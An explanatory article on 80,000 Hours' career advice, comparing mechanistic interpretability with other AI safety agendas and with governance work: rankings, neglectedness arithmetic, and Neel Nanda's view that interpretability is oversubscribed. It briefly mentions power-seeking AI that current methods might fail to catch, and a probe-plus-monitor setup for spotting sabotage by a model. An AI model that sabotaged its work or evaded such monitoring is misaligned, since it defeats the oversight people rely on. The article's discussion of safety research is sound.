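# 80,000 Hours' career advice on mechanistic interpretability compared with other AI safety and governance work

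## What 80,000 Hours publishes and what counts as a recommendation

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its staff of more than fifty write guides, career reviews and profiles of world problems, record a podcast, make videos, pick vacancies for a job board and advise people one to one. By its own count, 80,000 Hours had drawn more than 10 million readers to its website by early 2026, and over 3,000 people had reported significantly changing their career plans because of its advice.

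According to *Our donors*, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations up to January 2026, more than £20 million of it from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Older articles call this funder Open Philanthropy; it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving also makes grants for AI safety work, so 80,000 Hours and much of the field it advises on share a funder. In *Research process and principles*, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most of its outside advisers share its basic worldview, and that it would probably struggle to find out if that worldview were deeply mistaken.

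Part of that worldview is that risks from AI are the world's most pressing problem, a position 80,000 Hours has held since 2016 and defends at length in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It continued to cover other problems for years, but early in 2025 it decided to put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it would keep old articles on other problems online, publish few new ones, and raise the job board's bar for roles outside AI. The staff first justified the move by calling AGI by 2030 plausible. In 2026 they changed the wording to "within the next decade". They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but they give each period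 a probability of less than half.

Some of 80,000 Hours' audience disliked its narrower focus on AI. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument, wanted a sister organisation to cover AI so that 80,000 Hours could stay broad. 80,000 Hours staff replied that they had to decide what to do with the people and website they already had.

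80,000 Hours has settled on AI as its focus, but it still has to say which work on AI to do. In 2025, its staff adopted the test of how much a piece of work helps make AI go better, which doesn't settle whether someone should choose a research laboratory or a government ministry.

### Looking inside a model, and governing one

A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network's outputs are good. When the network handles a prompt, it computes more numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. Engineers can read all of these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses these internal numbers to work out how a network produces its behaviour.

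Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a technique called activation patching when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025. In his example, a researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then which sport Babe Ruth plays. The researcher then runs the Babe Ruth question again, but replaces the activations in one part of the network with those from the Michael Jordan question. If the answer changes, that part probably holds the relevant fact. Nobody can do this kind of controlled experiment on a living brain.

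Researchers can do much other technical safety research without examining a model's internal workings. 80,000 Hours' career review of the field, *AI safety technical research*, covers several examples. Some researchers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Others work on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is unsafe, or on robustness, which means getting a model to keep behaving well on unfamiliar inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is one part of interpretability, the wider effort to explain in human terms why AI systems do what they do.

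AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and company decisions that shape how AI is developed and used. It includes government jobs, which can involve developing, enacting and enforcing AI policy, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*. It also includes technical governance, which uses technical expertise to inform and shape that policy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the main prerequisite for this work is a quantitative background, especially in computer science or machine learning, but being able to explain technical ideas well to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier. A programmer who could learn to do activation patching may well be a candidate for governance too, and could use the comparison to choose between interpretability and governance.

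80,000 Hours ranks broad career paths. AI governance is one of these paths, while mechanistic interpretability is only one agenda within another, technical research.

### What one more person adds

To compare a year spent on one problem with a year spent on another, 80,000 Hours uses a method that began at Coefficient Giving. It estimates the good that one extra person does as a product of three ratios, which 80,000 Hours defines in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Written out, they are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order:

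$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{proportional increase in effort}}\times\frac{\text{proportional increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The intermediate terms now cancel because 80,000 Hours redefined solvability as the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Staff previously scored it by qualitative judgement.

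Neglectedness is where headcount comes in. In a field of *n* people, one more is an increase of 1/*n*. For that person's value to shrink at the same rate, a given percentage increase in effort has to buy the same progress whether the field is small or large. That is what logarithmic returns mean, and 80,000 Hours, in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, treats them as the most plausible shape. If *P* is the good that *n* people achieve, and *k* is a constant that combines scale and solvability, then

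$$P(n)=k\ln n,\qquad P(n+1)-P(n)=k\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\approx\frac{k}{n}$$

Growing a field from 50 people to 100 adds exactly as much as growing it from 500 to 1,000, but the second step takes ten times as many recruits, so each recruit adds about a tenth as much.

80,000 Hours presents this as a rule of thumb and says returns might diminish faster or slightly slower. They might even increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, which would cover mechanistic interpretability in its early days but not now. Where a problem needs a single lasting solution, what matters is all the effort people have ever put into it, and this year's headcount is only a rough measure of that. The essay *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

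The method suits research agendas as well as whole problems, since 80,000 Hours recommends it for comparing projects within an area, such as malaria research and HIV research. 80,000 Hours also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, so comparing the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability with the number working on all of AI governance may favor interpretability.

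80,000 Hours also scores personal fit, which is how well a given person would do in the work compared with others who do it. All scores use a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten, so a tenfold difference in headcount is worth two points. The personal-fit rubric puts the same two-point gap between someone who is a reasonable match for a field and someone who could lead it. The staff treat any total difference of three points or fewer as a close call, and they want readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt". Under this scoring, a tenfold difference in headcount is not by itself a good enough reason for someone exceptional at one kind of work to switch to another where they would be merely competent.

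### What 80,000 Hours stands behind

80,000 Hours mostly presents its advice to readers in pages rather than as scores and ratios, and it endorses some pages far more firmly than others. It says most of its articles represent their authors' views, with plenty of input from colleagues. On a few questions, it assigns someone to gather opinions from inside and outside the organisation and settle on an institutional position, though staff may still disagree with it. Its list of the most pressing problems and its page of top career paths are two of these positions.

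That makes an explicit ranking of paths the strongest statement on offer. As it stood in September 2025, 80,000 Hours' ranking ordered the paths roughly by expected impact, holding personal fit fixed, and it had AI governance first and technical safety research second. Here the organisation is giving its own verdict. It adds that the best openings in a lower path will often beat most of those in a higher one, and since the ranking covers only whole paths, nobody can read off it a view about mechanistic interpretability. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* had no numbers. Six paths had the label "Key bottleneck" instead, technical governance among them, and technical safety research did not. (A different label, "Recommended", separates nothing here, because the reviews of technical research and of technical governance both have it, in identical words.)

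An unordered list is a much weaker recommendation than a ranked one. The review of technical research lists eight approaches, unranked, under a heading about "exciting approaches". Interpretability is fourth, with mechanistic interpretability as an example. A reader can fairly conclude that 80,000 Hours thinks interpretability is worth doing, but its position in the list doesn't indicate its priority. In the same review, 80,000 Hours also says that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work.

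80,000 Hours is even less committed to the opinions of its podcast guests. Wiblin's published summary of the Nanda interview has a heading for Nanda's view that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. Including it shows that the staff thought the view worth hearing, but 80,000 Hours says only that the expertise of podcast guests in general informs its work. It applies a stricter standard to articles by outside experts, which staff review, checking that they themselves accept the argument.

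Job listings are the easiest of 80,000 Hours' publications to read too much into. When 80,000 Hours lists a vacancy, it endorses the role as possibly among the best opportunities for some readers, but it expressly does not endorse the employer. The job board's employer page for Coefficient Giving carries a disclaimer that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Checking a role normally takes less than a minute if the organisation and type of role are familiar. Some roles are listed mainly because they build skills. Staff also say that the number of roles in an area does not indicate how important they think it is, so a long run of interpretability vacancies would show little more than that employers are hiring.

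### Small, crowded and hard to enter

Readers who ask whether a field has room for them often run three separate claims together.

Technical AI safety is a small field. The review of technical research calls it highly neglected and cites a 2022 estimate of around 300 people working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. That estimate is old, and in the transcript of the 2025 interview, Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability alone has grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. The two counts may not cover the same kind of person, because much academic interpretability work isn't labelled as safety research. Still, a few hundred people is very few compared with most professions.

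80,000 Hours also warns, in the same review where it describes the field as neglected, that roles in the field can be very hard to get, which it attributes to a shortage of managers. A field can need many more researchers and still lack people to supervise them. Competition also affects how much impact a person has by taking a job, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking how likely it is that someone else would step in. If the runner-up is nearly as good, the person hired adds only the difference between them.

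A field is crowded when it has such a large share of the available people that one more would do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours makes this kind of comparison in *Building the field of AI safety*, which calls fieldbuilding, the work of developing talent and infrastructure for AI safety, "badly neglected" because many qualified people go into direct work instead. This is consistent with also calling technical research neglected, because that claim compares technical research with the size of the problem rather than with fieldbuilding.

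All three claims can be true at once. Suppose one research agenda has 200 people, another has 40, and the two are equally promising, so *k* is the same for both. Both agendas are small, scoring about 7.4 and 8.8 on the 80,000 Hours rubric, which gives 0 to a problem with a million full-time workers and 12 to a problem with one. But an extra person adds *k*/200 to the first agenda and *k*/40 to the second, five times as much, so the larger agenda is crowded. If 1,000 people apply for 20 posts in the larger agenda, it is also hard to enter.

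If we instead assume that the larger agenda is five times as promising as the smaller one, it is no longer crowded, because an extra person adds as much to either, even though the numbers of researchers and applicants have not changed. Showing that mechanistic interpretability is crowded therefore requires judging how much it can achieve compared with the alternatives, which counts of researchers or applicants don't measure.

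## Technical research and governance: how the ranking changed

80,000 Hours listed AI governance above technical safety research in 2018, below it in 2022, and above it again in 2024. The reasons its staff gave are more useful than the order, because some concern how much one more person can contribute, while others show only that governance matters.

### The order before 2024

The early guides were mostly for technical people. In *AI safety syllabus*, Leike (2016) listed reading for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science and told them that research employers usually expected a PhD. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had also published a guide for machine learning engineers and a podcast episode on whether to enter the field through a PhD or programming.

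80,000 Hours published its *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in June 2017. Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote it with help from 80,000 Hours staff. He called policy "just as important" as technical research and relatively more neglected, since the number of technical researchers had grown dramatically. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems of the future. Much of the rest dealt with nearer-term issues such as driverless cars and drones.

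In 2018, 80,000 Hours published a numbered list of ten "priority paths", with AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second. It called all ten extremely competitive. 80,000 Hours didn't explain the order in the summary it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the numbers may not have been a strict ranking.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours published a longer case for government careers, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. Its staff talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several other people. They concluded that the US government would probably be a key actor, that it was short of people who understood AI, and that one official could have a lot of influence. The current version, *Working in US AI policy*, revised in 2023, roughly estimates that influence. In a very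 simple model, the average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service. Dividing the government's discretionary budget among the roughly 12,000 people who are either in that service or political appointees gives about $142 million each per year. The staff treat this as more of an upper bound, because the same dollars count towards several people. They made no matching estimate for a technical researcher, so the figures support a career in government but don't show that it is better than one in a laboratory.

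*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an 80,000 Hours career review posted by Todd (2021), warned that policy research had until recently been very hard to get into for anyone who couldn't quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Mentors and jobs were scarce, and nobody had yet formulated the key questions clearly. The staff still considered policy work as important as technical work and more neglected, with only a handful of long-term policy researchers compared with perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical ones. They suggested that people who couldn't get a research post either keep building expertise until the field had developed or aim for practical policy jobs, which "could absorb hundreds of people".

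80,000 Hours has given a rough number for how hard a kind of work is to enter and suggested an alternative. It was also already steering technical people towards policy. For the policy path, it most recommended a machine learning degree to anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science school.

Technical research moved to the top a few months later. Todd announced the change on 25 March 2022 in a Twitter thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, and explained that demand for AI safety engineers seemed to have risen significantly. He called the ranking "sketchy" and said that personal fit usually mattered more. Nothing in the thread suggests that the staff had come to think less of policy. Two years later, a rise in the number of jobs helped move governance back up.

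### The nine reasons of August 2024

In late August 2024, 80,000 Hours published *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, which ranked governance and policy first and moved technical safety research down to second. Of the nine reasons the staff gave, four concern openings, two concern how undeveloped governance is, one concerns the range of risks governance covers, and two concern the need for policy even if technical work succeeds.

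The number of governance roles was growing especially fast, and governments seemed readier to act than they had a few years earlier. Staff also thought it had become clearer that governance jobs inside the main AI organisations could be critical. Many experts were increasingly excited about technical AI governance, such as designing policies on computing power or norms for testing models for dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours also knew of many people with technical talent and track records who were choosing governance because they thought they could do more good there.

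Openings affect what one more person can add, since nobody can do a government job without being in government. In a 2023 review, 80,000 Hours had said it knew of few openings in advocacy or in third-party auditing of AI models, so the growth was a real change. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which uses data from the 80,000 Hours job board, also reports that demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, though staff selected the jobs on the board. However, someone who takes a job adds only the difference between what they and the runner-up would achieve, and the update has no figures on how many strong candidates were competing for the new roles.

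The people who switched from technical research to governance are better evidence because they had compared the two for someone with their own skills, as a programmer choosing between them needs to do. Still, 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many switched, and each person who moved slightly reduced how much the next could contribute.

The claim that governance was "a less developed field" than technical research bears most directly on how much one extra person adds, because a newcomer adds more to the smaller field if the two are equally promising. But the staff gave no headcounts, and a field can be less developed because its ideas are immature rather than because few people work in it. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, cites a 2025 estimate of 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers in AI safety. "Non-technical" isn't the same as governance, so this is only a rough guide. Taken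 at face value, the gap amounts to less than a fifth of a point on 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, well within what staff treat as a close call. The same source estimates that the non-technical group is growing by 30% a year and the technical group by 21%. If both rates continued, the non-technical group would be larger within three years.

The staff also noted that AI companies were now opposing policies meant to reduce risk, so more people might be needed to argue for sensible ones. Outside evidence supports this better than it supports the claim about governance as a whole. Dickens reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, and found that policy advocacy and communication to get measures implemented were neglected. Someone who went into policy research because governance was "less developed" might be joining a better-staffed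 part of the field.

Good governance also reduces more kinds of risk than technical research does. 80,000 Hours listed catastrophic misuse of AI, the potential suffering of digital minds, and stable totalitarianism, meaning a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely. The staff thought it plausible, "though highly uncertain", that risks other than misaligned AI could make up most of the possible bad outcomes. If they do, governance gets a higher score for scale. But a larger set of problems also takes more people to address, and someone drafting rules on digital minds does little to reduce the risk from bioweapons. To support a claim about the impact of one more person, 80,000 Hours would also need to show that extra effort reduces each of these risks about as much as it reduces the risk of misalignment.

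The last two reasons are about how governance and technical work depend on each other. Strategic decisions about AI development might be needed to give researchers more time to improve technical safety measures. And even if researchers made breakthroughs, governance would probably be needed to make sure companies used them consistently.

Both points may well be right, but they don't put governance ahead. Extra time is valuable partly because technical researchers can use it, and a law requiring safe systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build them. Suppose, as a simple model, that the value *V* of all this work is the amount of useful technical work *T* multiplied by the amount of useful governance work *G*, so that either is worthless without the other:

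$$V=T\times G,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial G}=T,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial T}=G$$

An extra unit of governance then adds *T*, and an extra unit of technical research adds *G*. The next person should therefore add more by working in governance only if less governance work than technical research has been done so far. This means the argument that policy is indispensable depends on the argument that the field is less developed, and 80,000 Hours gave the least detail for that second argument.

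The openings and the shortage of people give some support for moving governance up the ranking, at least for people who fit either path. The wider range of risks and the need for policy mostly show that governance is important. 80,000 Hours still rated technical safety research very highly, expected it to be the best choice for many people suited to it, and noted that some kinds of work could count as either technical research or governance.

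None of the nine reasons is about interpretability, and none is that technical research has too many people or that they are badly distributed among its agendas. The change applied as much to people working on robustness or control as to those working on mechanistic interpretability, so it was not a warning about interpretability in particular.

### The order in 2026

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours still explicitly ranked governance first. By June 2026 it had replaced the ranking with labels and split governance into three paths: technical governance, AI policy and strategy research, and AI policy in the US government. Of these, only technical governance was labelled a "Key bottleneck"; the other two, like technical safety research, had no label. For someone with a technical background, the new list is more informative than the 2024 ranking because it singles out the part of governance where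 their skills matter most.

The website's menu still lists governance first and technical research second, as it did in April 2026 and in the version of 9 November, when 80,000 Hours listed nine AI-focused paths. But menu order is weaker evidence than a stated ranking, because the menu has no explanation of its order. The order at the top may be left over from the old ranking.

The paths added during 2026 make the AI list look even less like a ranking. By June, it included AI safety advocacy and macrostrategy research, which tries to map how AI will transform the world. By November, it also included grantmaking for AI safety. The staff added all three at the bottom. If position showed priority, they would be unlikely to put grantmaking there, because they had called it a key bottleneck in June. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they explain that funding is growing rapidly, while a shortage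 of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. (The review discloses that it includes interviews with staff at Coefficient Giving, its author's former employer and 80,000 Hours' main funder.)

None of the three additions is a technical research path. They give people who could leave technical research more options, but they don't show that 80,000 Hours wants fewer people to do that research.

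### Are governments still ready to act?

One reason 80,000 Hours gave for the 2024 change, that governments were more poised to act, now looks noticeably dated. At the time, it could point to international summits, US export controls on AI hardware, President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. In its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours noted that President Trump had rolled back Biden's broad controls on advanced chips that year and shifted the focus to helping domestic AI progress. It also noted that stand-alone bills rarely pass in Congress.

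The guide makes a different case for going into policy. It advises readers to build skills and contacts early, because nobody can predict when a "policy window" will open, and starting after it opens may be too late. Congress, for instance, passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The guide suggests that readers who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years consider fellowships, congressional staff jobs and short master's programmes over long degrees. This case depends on the government becoming ready to act while the reader is still in a position to help, even if it isn't ready now.

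80,000 Hours is even more cautious in *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review that describes the path to influence as "long and politically constrained". Many roles are partisan, so which party holds power limits who can get them. In one poll, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the staff think public support isn't enough. They compare the situation with the opioid crisis, where deaths kept rising through 2022 even though Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. They think implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas.

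The review also recommends considering state governments, which move much faster than the federal government. According to the staff, state roles are less competitive and "the field is less saturated". The risk is that federal law could override what the states do. Saturation is close to crowding, so here 80,000 Hours does tell readers that one part of a career path has more room than another, and it says this separately from its claim about competition for jobs.

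The 2024 premise now looks weaker for the US federal government than when 80,000 Hours relied on it. People working there can still be useful. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours staff, for the older policy guide, that they more often did good by stopping harmful policies than by starting helpful ones, and a government less interested in AI safety may give them more to stop. 80,000 Hours has revisited the politics, but its 2026 review doesn't return to the comparison with technical research or say whether a less receptive federal government would change the ranking.

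80,000 Hours tells technical people who are still interested in policy jobs that experience in industry or technical research is often worth more there than a generic policy background, and that they don't need to be at the research frontier. But it says that building relationships matters as much as expertise, and that people who find Washington's culture of networking and status draining might do better in policy research or technical governance.

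## Interpretability among the technical agendas, and the warning that it draws too many people

80,000 Hours' written advice does little to help people in technical research choose an agenda. Its review of technical research, published in 2023 and still online in August 2026, lists eight approaches without ranking them. Besides interpretability, they include learning from human feedback and cooperative AI, which tries to stop systems that are safe on their own from causing harm together. For interpretability, the staff point readers to a paper on how AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, learned chess, and to Nanda's list of ways the research might reduce existential risk. The staff don't say how many people work on any of the eight approaches, or which approach most needs more people.

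The review's tests of personal fit don't help applicants choose between the agendas either. They distinguish empirical research (experiments on existing models) from theoretical research, and people who lead projects from people who contribute to them. One test, from Google DeepMind, is whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone who passes could probably work on either interpretability or robustness.

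### The headcount behind "highly neglected"

80,000 Hours has described its 2022 estimate of about 300 people in two ways. In the review, it is the number of people doing technical work, with a 90% confidence interval of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. In the summary of the 2022 problem profile on AI risk that Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours, it is the total number working on technical research, strategy, policy and advocacy. About two-thirds of those people did technical research, which would make roughly 200. Hilton reached the total by going through a database of AI organisations and guessing what share of each one's staff worked directly on existential risk, and thought the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 1,500.

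Both figures are now well out of date. In its 2025 problem profile, 80,000 Hours cited a newer count of 1,100 people, but said this might be an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Its staff estimated that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. They still considered this very few, noting that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

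If the field had grown from 300 people to 3,000, then under the 1/*n* rule each new person would contribute a tenth as much as before. The real drop is probably smaller because the later estimate includes people working on a wider set of risks. But anyone who reads only the career review will think the field is less crowded than 80,000 Hours now believes.

The two problem profiles also differ in how much they cover interpretability. Hilton's 2022 summary treats technical research as a single option, without comparing agendas. In the comments, one reader came close to warning about crowding, arguing that AI companies would probably pursue interpretability and robustness anyway because both help to advance AI, so 80,000 Hours could direct people to work "even more central to safety". A colleague of Hilton's had already answered an earlier version of this worry by saying that people who try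 to make AI safer will probably help on balance. That reply defends the field as a whole but doesn't address whether people in it are working on the right agendas.

The 2025 profile lists mechanistic interpretability and evaluations, which test how models behave in artificial scenarios, as ways to find out whether a system is dangerous. The staff report that researchers find both kinds of work extremely challenging, and that it is far from clear that existing methods would catch a power-seeking AI in time. If this doubt is right, each person in interpretability accomplishes less, no matter how many people work in the field.

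The warning that interpretability has too many people came from a guest on the podcast, four years after another guest had described the field as having hardly anyone in it. The career review, the main text of the 2025 profile and Hilton's summary do not include this warning.

### A bet that few others were making

Chris Olah had led the interpretability team at OpenAI before helping to start Anthropic, which had 17 staff when Wiblin interviewed him in 2021. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. (A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together do something recognisable, such as detecting a curve.) The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters. One way to close the gap was to use more people, and Olah said that having 1,000 of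 them systematically audit networks didn't seem entirely crazy. Perhaps 10 people were working on the problem, and Wiblin asked why there shouldn't be 10,000 or even 100,000.

They were imagining a future in which a lot depended on neural networks, not advising people to change careers immediately. Anthropic's most urgent vacancies were for two engineers to work on its computing cluster and a security specialist. Olah expected one of the engineers to save researchers more than an hour for every hour worked. Even when interpretability had very few researchers, one of its leading figures thought that someone other than a researcher might be the more valuable hire.

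In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, released a week later, Olah explained the choice of field by comparing research to a market. A researcher can work on something everyone agrees is important and get a result a few weeks earlier, or try to beat the market by finding something others undervalue. Olah bet that people could understand neural networks if they put in enough effort, and most other researchers weren't making that bet.

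Hundreds of people have gone into interpretability since Olah argued for doing so in 2021. If anything, his argument now favors looking at less popular agendas, at least for people without an unusual idea about how to do interpretability better.

Nanda benefited from the same timing. In the second part of the 2025 interview, released as a separate episode, Nanda said that the field was tiny at the time, and that people who join a small, fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with their ability. Someone joining mechanistic interpretability now will find many people with more experience, but a newcomer to a smaller agenda might still get that head start if it grows.

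### Nanda's warning

80,000 Hours released the first part of the interview in September 2025. Near the end, Wiblin asked what Nanda would tell someone choosing between mechanistic interpretability and something else. Nanda first defended the field, and wasn't sure that the expected value of entering it had fallen much in the past few years. But Nanda said that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect the field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed".

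Nanda's main explanation was that interpretability is a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas such as control or model organisms (models deliberately made to misbehave so that researchers can study them), and beginners can run experiments without much computing power. Earlier in the episode, Nanda said that interpretability researchers are good at publicising their work, while most safety researchers are bad at it.

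Nanda also worried that too few people seemed excited about making AI safe in the first place. Nanda's examples of such work were robustness against deliberate attacks and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Nanda said anyone "kind of indifferent" between the options should probably go to a more neglected subfield.

Nanda explained why people are drawn to interpretability but gave no headcounts and didn't estimate how much one more person would add to each agenda, so the warning is an expert's impression, though a credible one. Nanda runs an interpretability team, had supervised about 50 junior researchers, and was inviting applications for the next group during the same conversation, so telling some listeners to go elsewhere went against Nanda's interest as a recruiter. As an example, Nanda said it was a great outcome that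 Cody Rushing, a former trainee, now works on control at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Nanda also said that how neglected each area is relative to the others can change quite rapidly, and the interview is now more than a year old.

Just before this warning, Nanda made a different claim that is easy to confuse with it. Some interpretability researchers hope to reverse-engineer models completely, so that they could guarantee a model isn't deceiving anyone. Nanda once shared that hope but now thinks too much of the field is pursuing it, though some of it should. Nanda now prefers more modest tools such as probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that check whether a model's activations contain a particular concept, such as the idea that a request is harmful.

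That is a claim about how interpretability researchers should divide up the work within their field. If they all switched to probes, each might become more or less useful, but the field would stay the same size. Nanda thinks there are now more projects that are clearly useful, which is a reason to think the field has room for more people than it used to.

Work on probes can also belong to both interpretability and control. Suppose a company wants a second AI to watch a model for signs of sabotage. Nanda estimates that if a cheap probe picks out the most suspicious 1% of cases and the second AI checks only those, the cost falls about a hundredfold. A person who already has interpretability skills may therefore be able to help a more neglected agenda without starting again.

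### Does it matter who moves?

Nanda gave several reasons not to take the warning too far. One was that AI safety as a whole is badly short of people, and that a much larger share of AI researchers should work on every part of it, including interpretability. This is a good reason for someone outside the field to join, but it doesn't help someone who has already decided to join choose between interpretability and control, because it applies to both.

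Nanda also thought that people in AI safety treat researchers as more interchangeable than they are. He expected to be much less effective in another subfield, even ignoring his experience in interpretability, partly because he needed quick feedback from experiments.

Wiblin found it unintuitive that someone could be an extremely strong fit for mechanistic interpretability but not for model organisms, scalable oversight or control, and asked whether 19- or 20-year-olds really differ much in this way. Wiblin acknowledged that the doubt might come from being so far from the field, since it was easy to imagine someone good at microeconomics and bad at macroeconomics.

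Nanda had no trial data, and replied that the best junior researchers in interpretability are far better than the merely decent ones. That may well be true, but it compares different people within one field, and Wiblin was asking about the same person in two fields. Nanda was less definite about that, and described three types of people. Some are driven and flexible enough to succeed almost anywhere. Others are excellent experimental scientists, which people working on AI control had told Nanda is valuable there too. The third type is motivated by interpretability in particular, and only they clearly lose a lot by moving. Many of those who could go either way probably belong to the first two types.

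Nanda suggested trying several areas before deciding, because people who learn only about interpretability tend to conclude that it is amazing and never consider anything else.

Finally, Nanda said that a subfield can grow only as fast as its teams can hire and its senior people can mentor, however many newcomers are interested. Hilton had said much the same about the whole field in 2022, when a commenter asked why it was still so small. Because of this limit, Nanda wanted people to apply widely. It would be a shame, Nanda said, if someone slightly below the bar for control but solid for interpretability tried only control and failed.

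A smaller agenda isn't always the better choice when mentors are scarce. If control has few people able to supervise beginners, the tenth newcomer of the year may achieve very little there. Some people can learn more in an established field, even a crowded one. Nanda recommended some interpretability practice to people struggling to get into any part of AI safety, because it takes few resources to start and teaches technical skills.

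After giving the warning, Nanda still spent several minutes explaining how to get into the field. He recommended working through ARENA, a set of free coding tutorials, then replicating a paper and trying lots of tiny projects. He also recommended applying to MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. Wiblin then asked who was hiring.

Wiblin's written summary is similarly mixed. It gives reasons why the field is probably too popular, reasons why it still needs people, and four practical tips. The tips are all about getting started in interpretability. They omit Nanda's advice that people without a preference should probably choose something more neglected, which an undecided reader would need most.

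### How much better would someone have to be?

The disagreement between Nanda and Wiblin matters because the 1/*n* rule can require a very large difference in fit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one subfield has 300 people, another has 60, and the two are equally useful. Under the rule, a person would have to be more than five times as productive in the larger subfield as in the smaller one to justify joining it.

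More generally, let *r* be how many times as productive the person would be in the larger subfield. Let *n* be the number of people in each subfield and *k* its usefulness, with *L* for the larger and *S* for the smaller. The larger one is the better choice when

$$r>\frac{k_S}{k_L}\times\frac{n_L}{n_S}$$

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

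| Assumption | How many times as productive the person must be in the larger subfield |
|---|---|
| 300 people and 60 people, equally useful | More than 5 |
| The smaller subfield is twice as useful | More than 10 |
| The larger subfield is twice as useful | More than 2.5 |
| The smaller subfield has 150 people | More than 2 |
| Returns diminish more slowly, as 1/√*n* | More than about 2.2 |
| The person is four times as likely to find a supervised place in the larger subfield | More than 1.25 |

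If Wiblin is right that most beginners would do about equally well in several agendas, *r* is close to 1, and most of them should choose the smaller subfield in every row. The last row, which reflects Nanda's point about mentors, is the closest call. Someone with an offer from a good interpretability team and no prospects in control may be right to take it, even without any special talent for interpretability.

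The available headcounts by agenda are rough. The 2025 count that 80,000 Hours cites for its total of 1,100 people also lists a size and a single category for each technical organisation. Organisations in the interpretability category together have about 122 full-time equivalents, roughly a fifth of the 620 in technical safety. Those in control have 11, and those in evaluations have 100.

The count has about eleven times as many people in interpretability as in control, an even larger ratio than in the invented example. But it puts each organisation in only one category, which distorts the comparison. All 40 people it counts at Anthropic are under interpretability, whatever they work on, while Google DeepMind's 30 are under miscellaneous research, even though Nanda's interpretability team is there. The 11 people counted under control don't include anyone who works on it at a large company.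 The count also leaves out most academics, and Nanda says many of them work on interpretability without talking much to the safety community.

Interpretability is only about 1.2 times as large as evaluations, a gap well within the error of the count. The two agendas that Nanda worried about most, scalable oversight and robustness, don't have their own categories in the count, so that part of the warning can't be tested with it. The count gives some support for sending an undecided person towards control, but almost none for sending them towards evaluations.

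## Where the job board, surveys and recent advice send people

80,000 Hours posts more than three thousand vacancies a year, according to its *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, and hear of other roles from experts, colleagues and people who write in. They ask readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral, because they expect to miss good roles at new organisations, at very large employers, and outside the United States and Britain.

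Staff also rate roles, and the ratings affect the order in which users see them. Under the "Recent Ranked" setting, a role with rating *r* that went up *d* working days ago gets this score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1000\,(r+1)}{d^{1.8}}$$

A role's place in the list depends heavily on when it was posted. To rank level with a five-day-old role, a ten-day-old one needs an *r* + 1 about 3.5 times as high, or about 2.1 times as high under a second setting, "Ranked", which has an exponent of 1.1.

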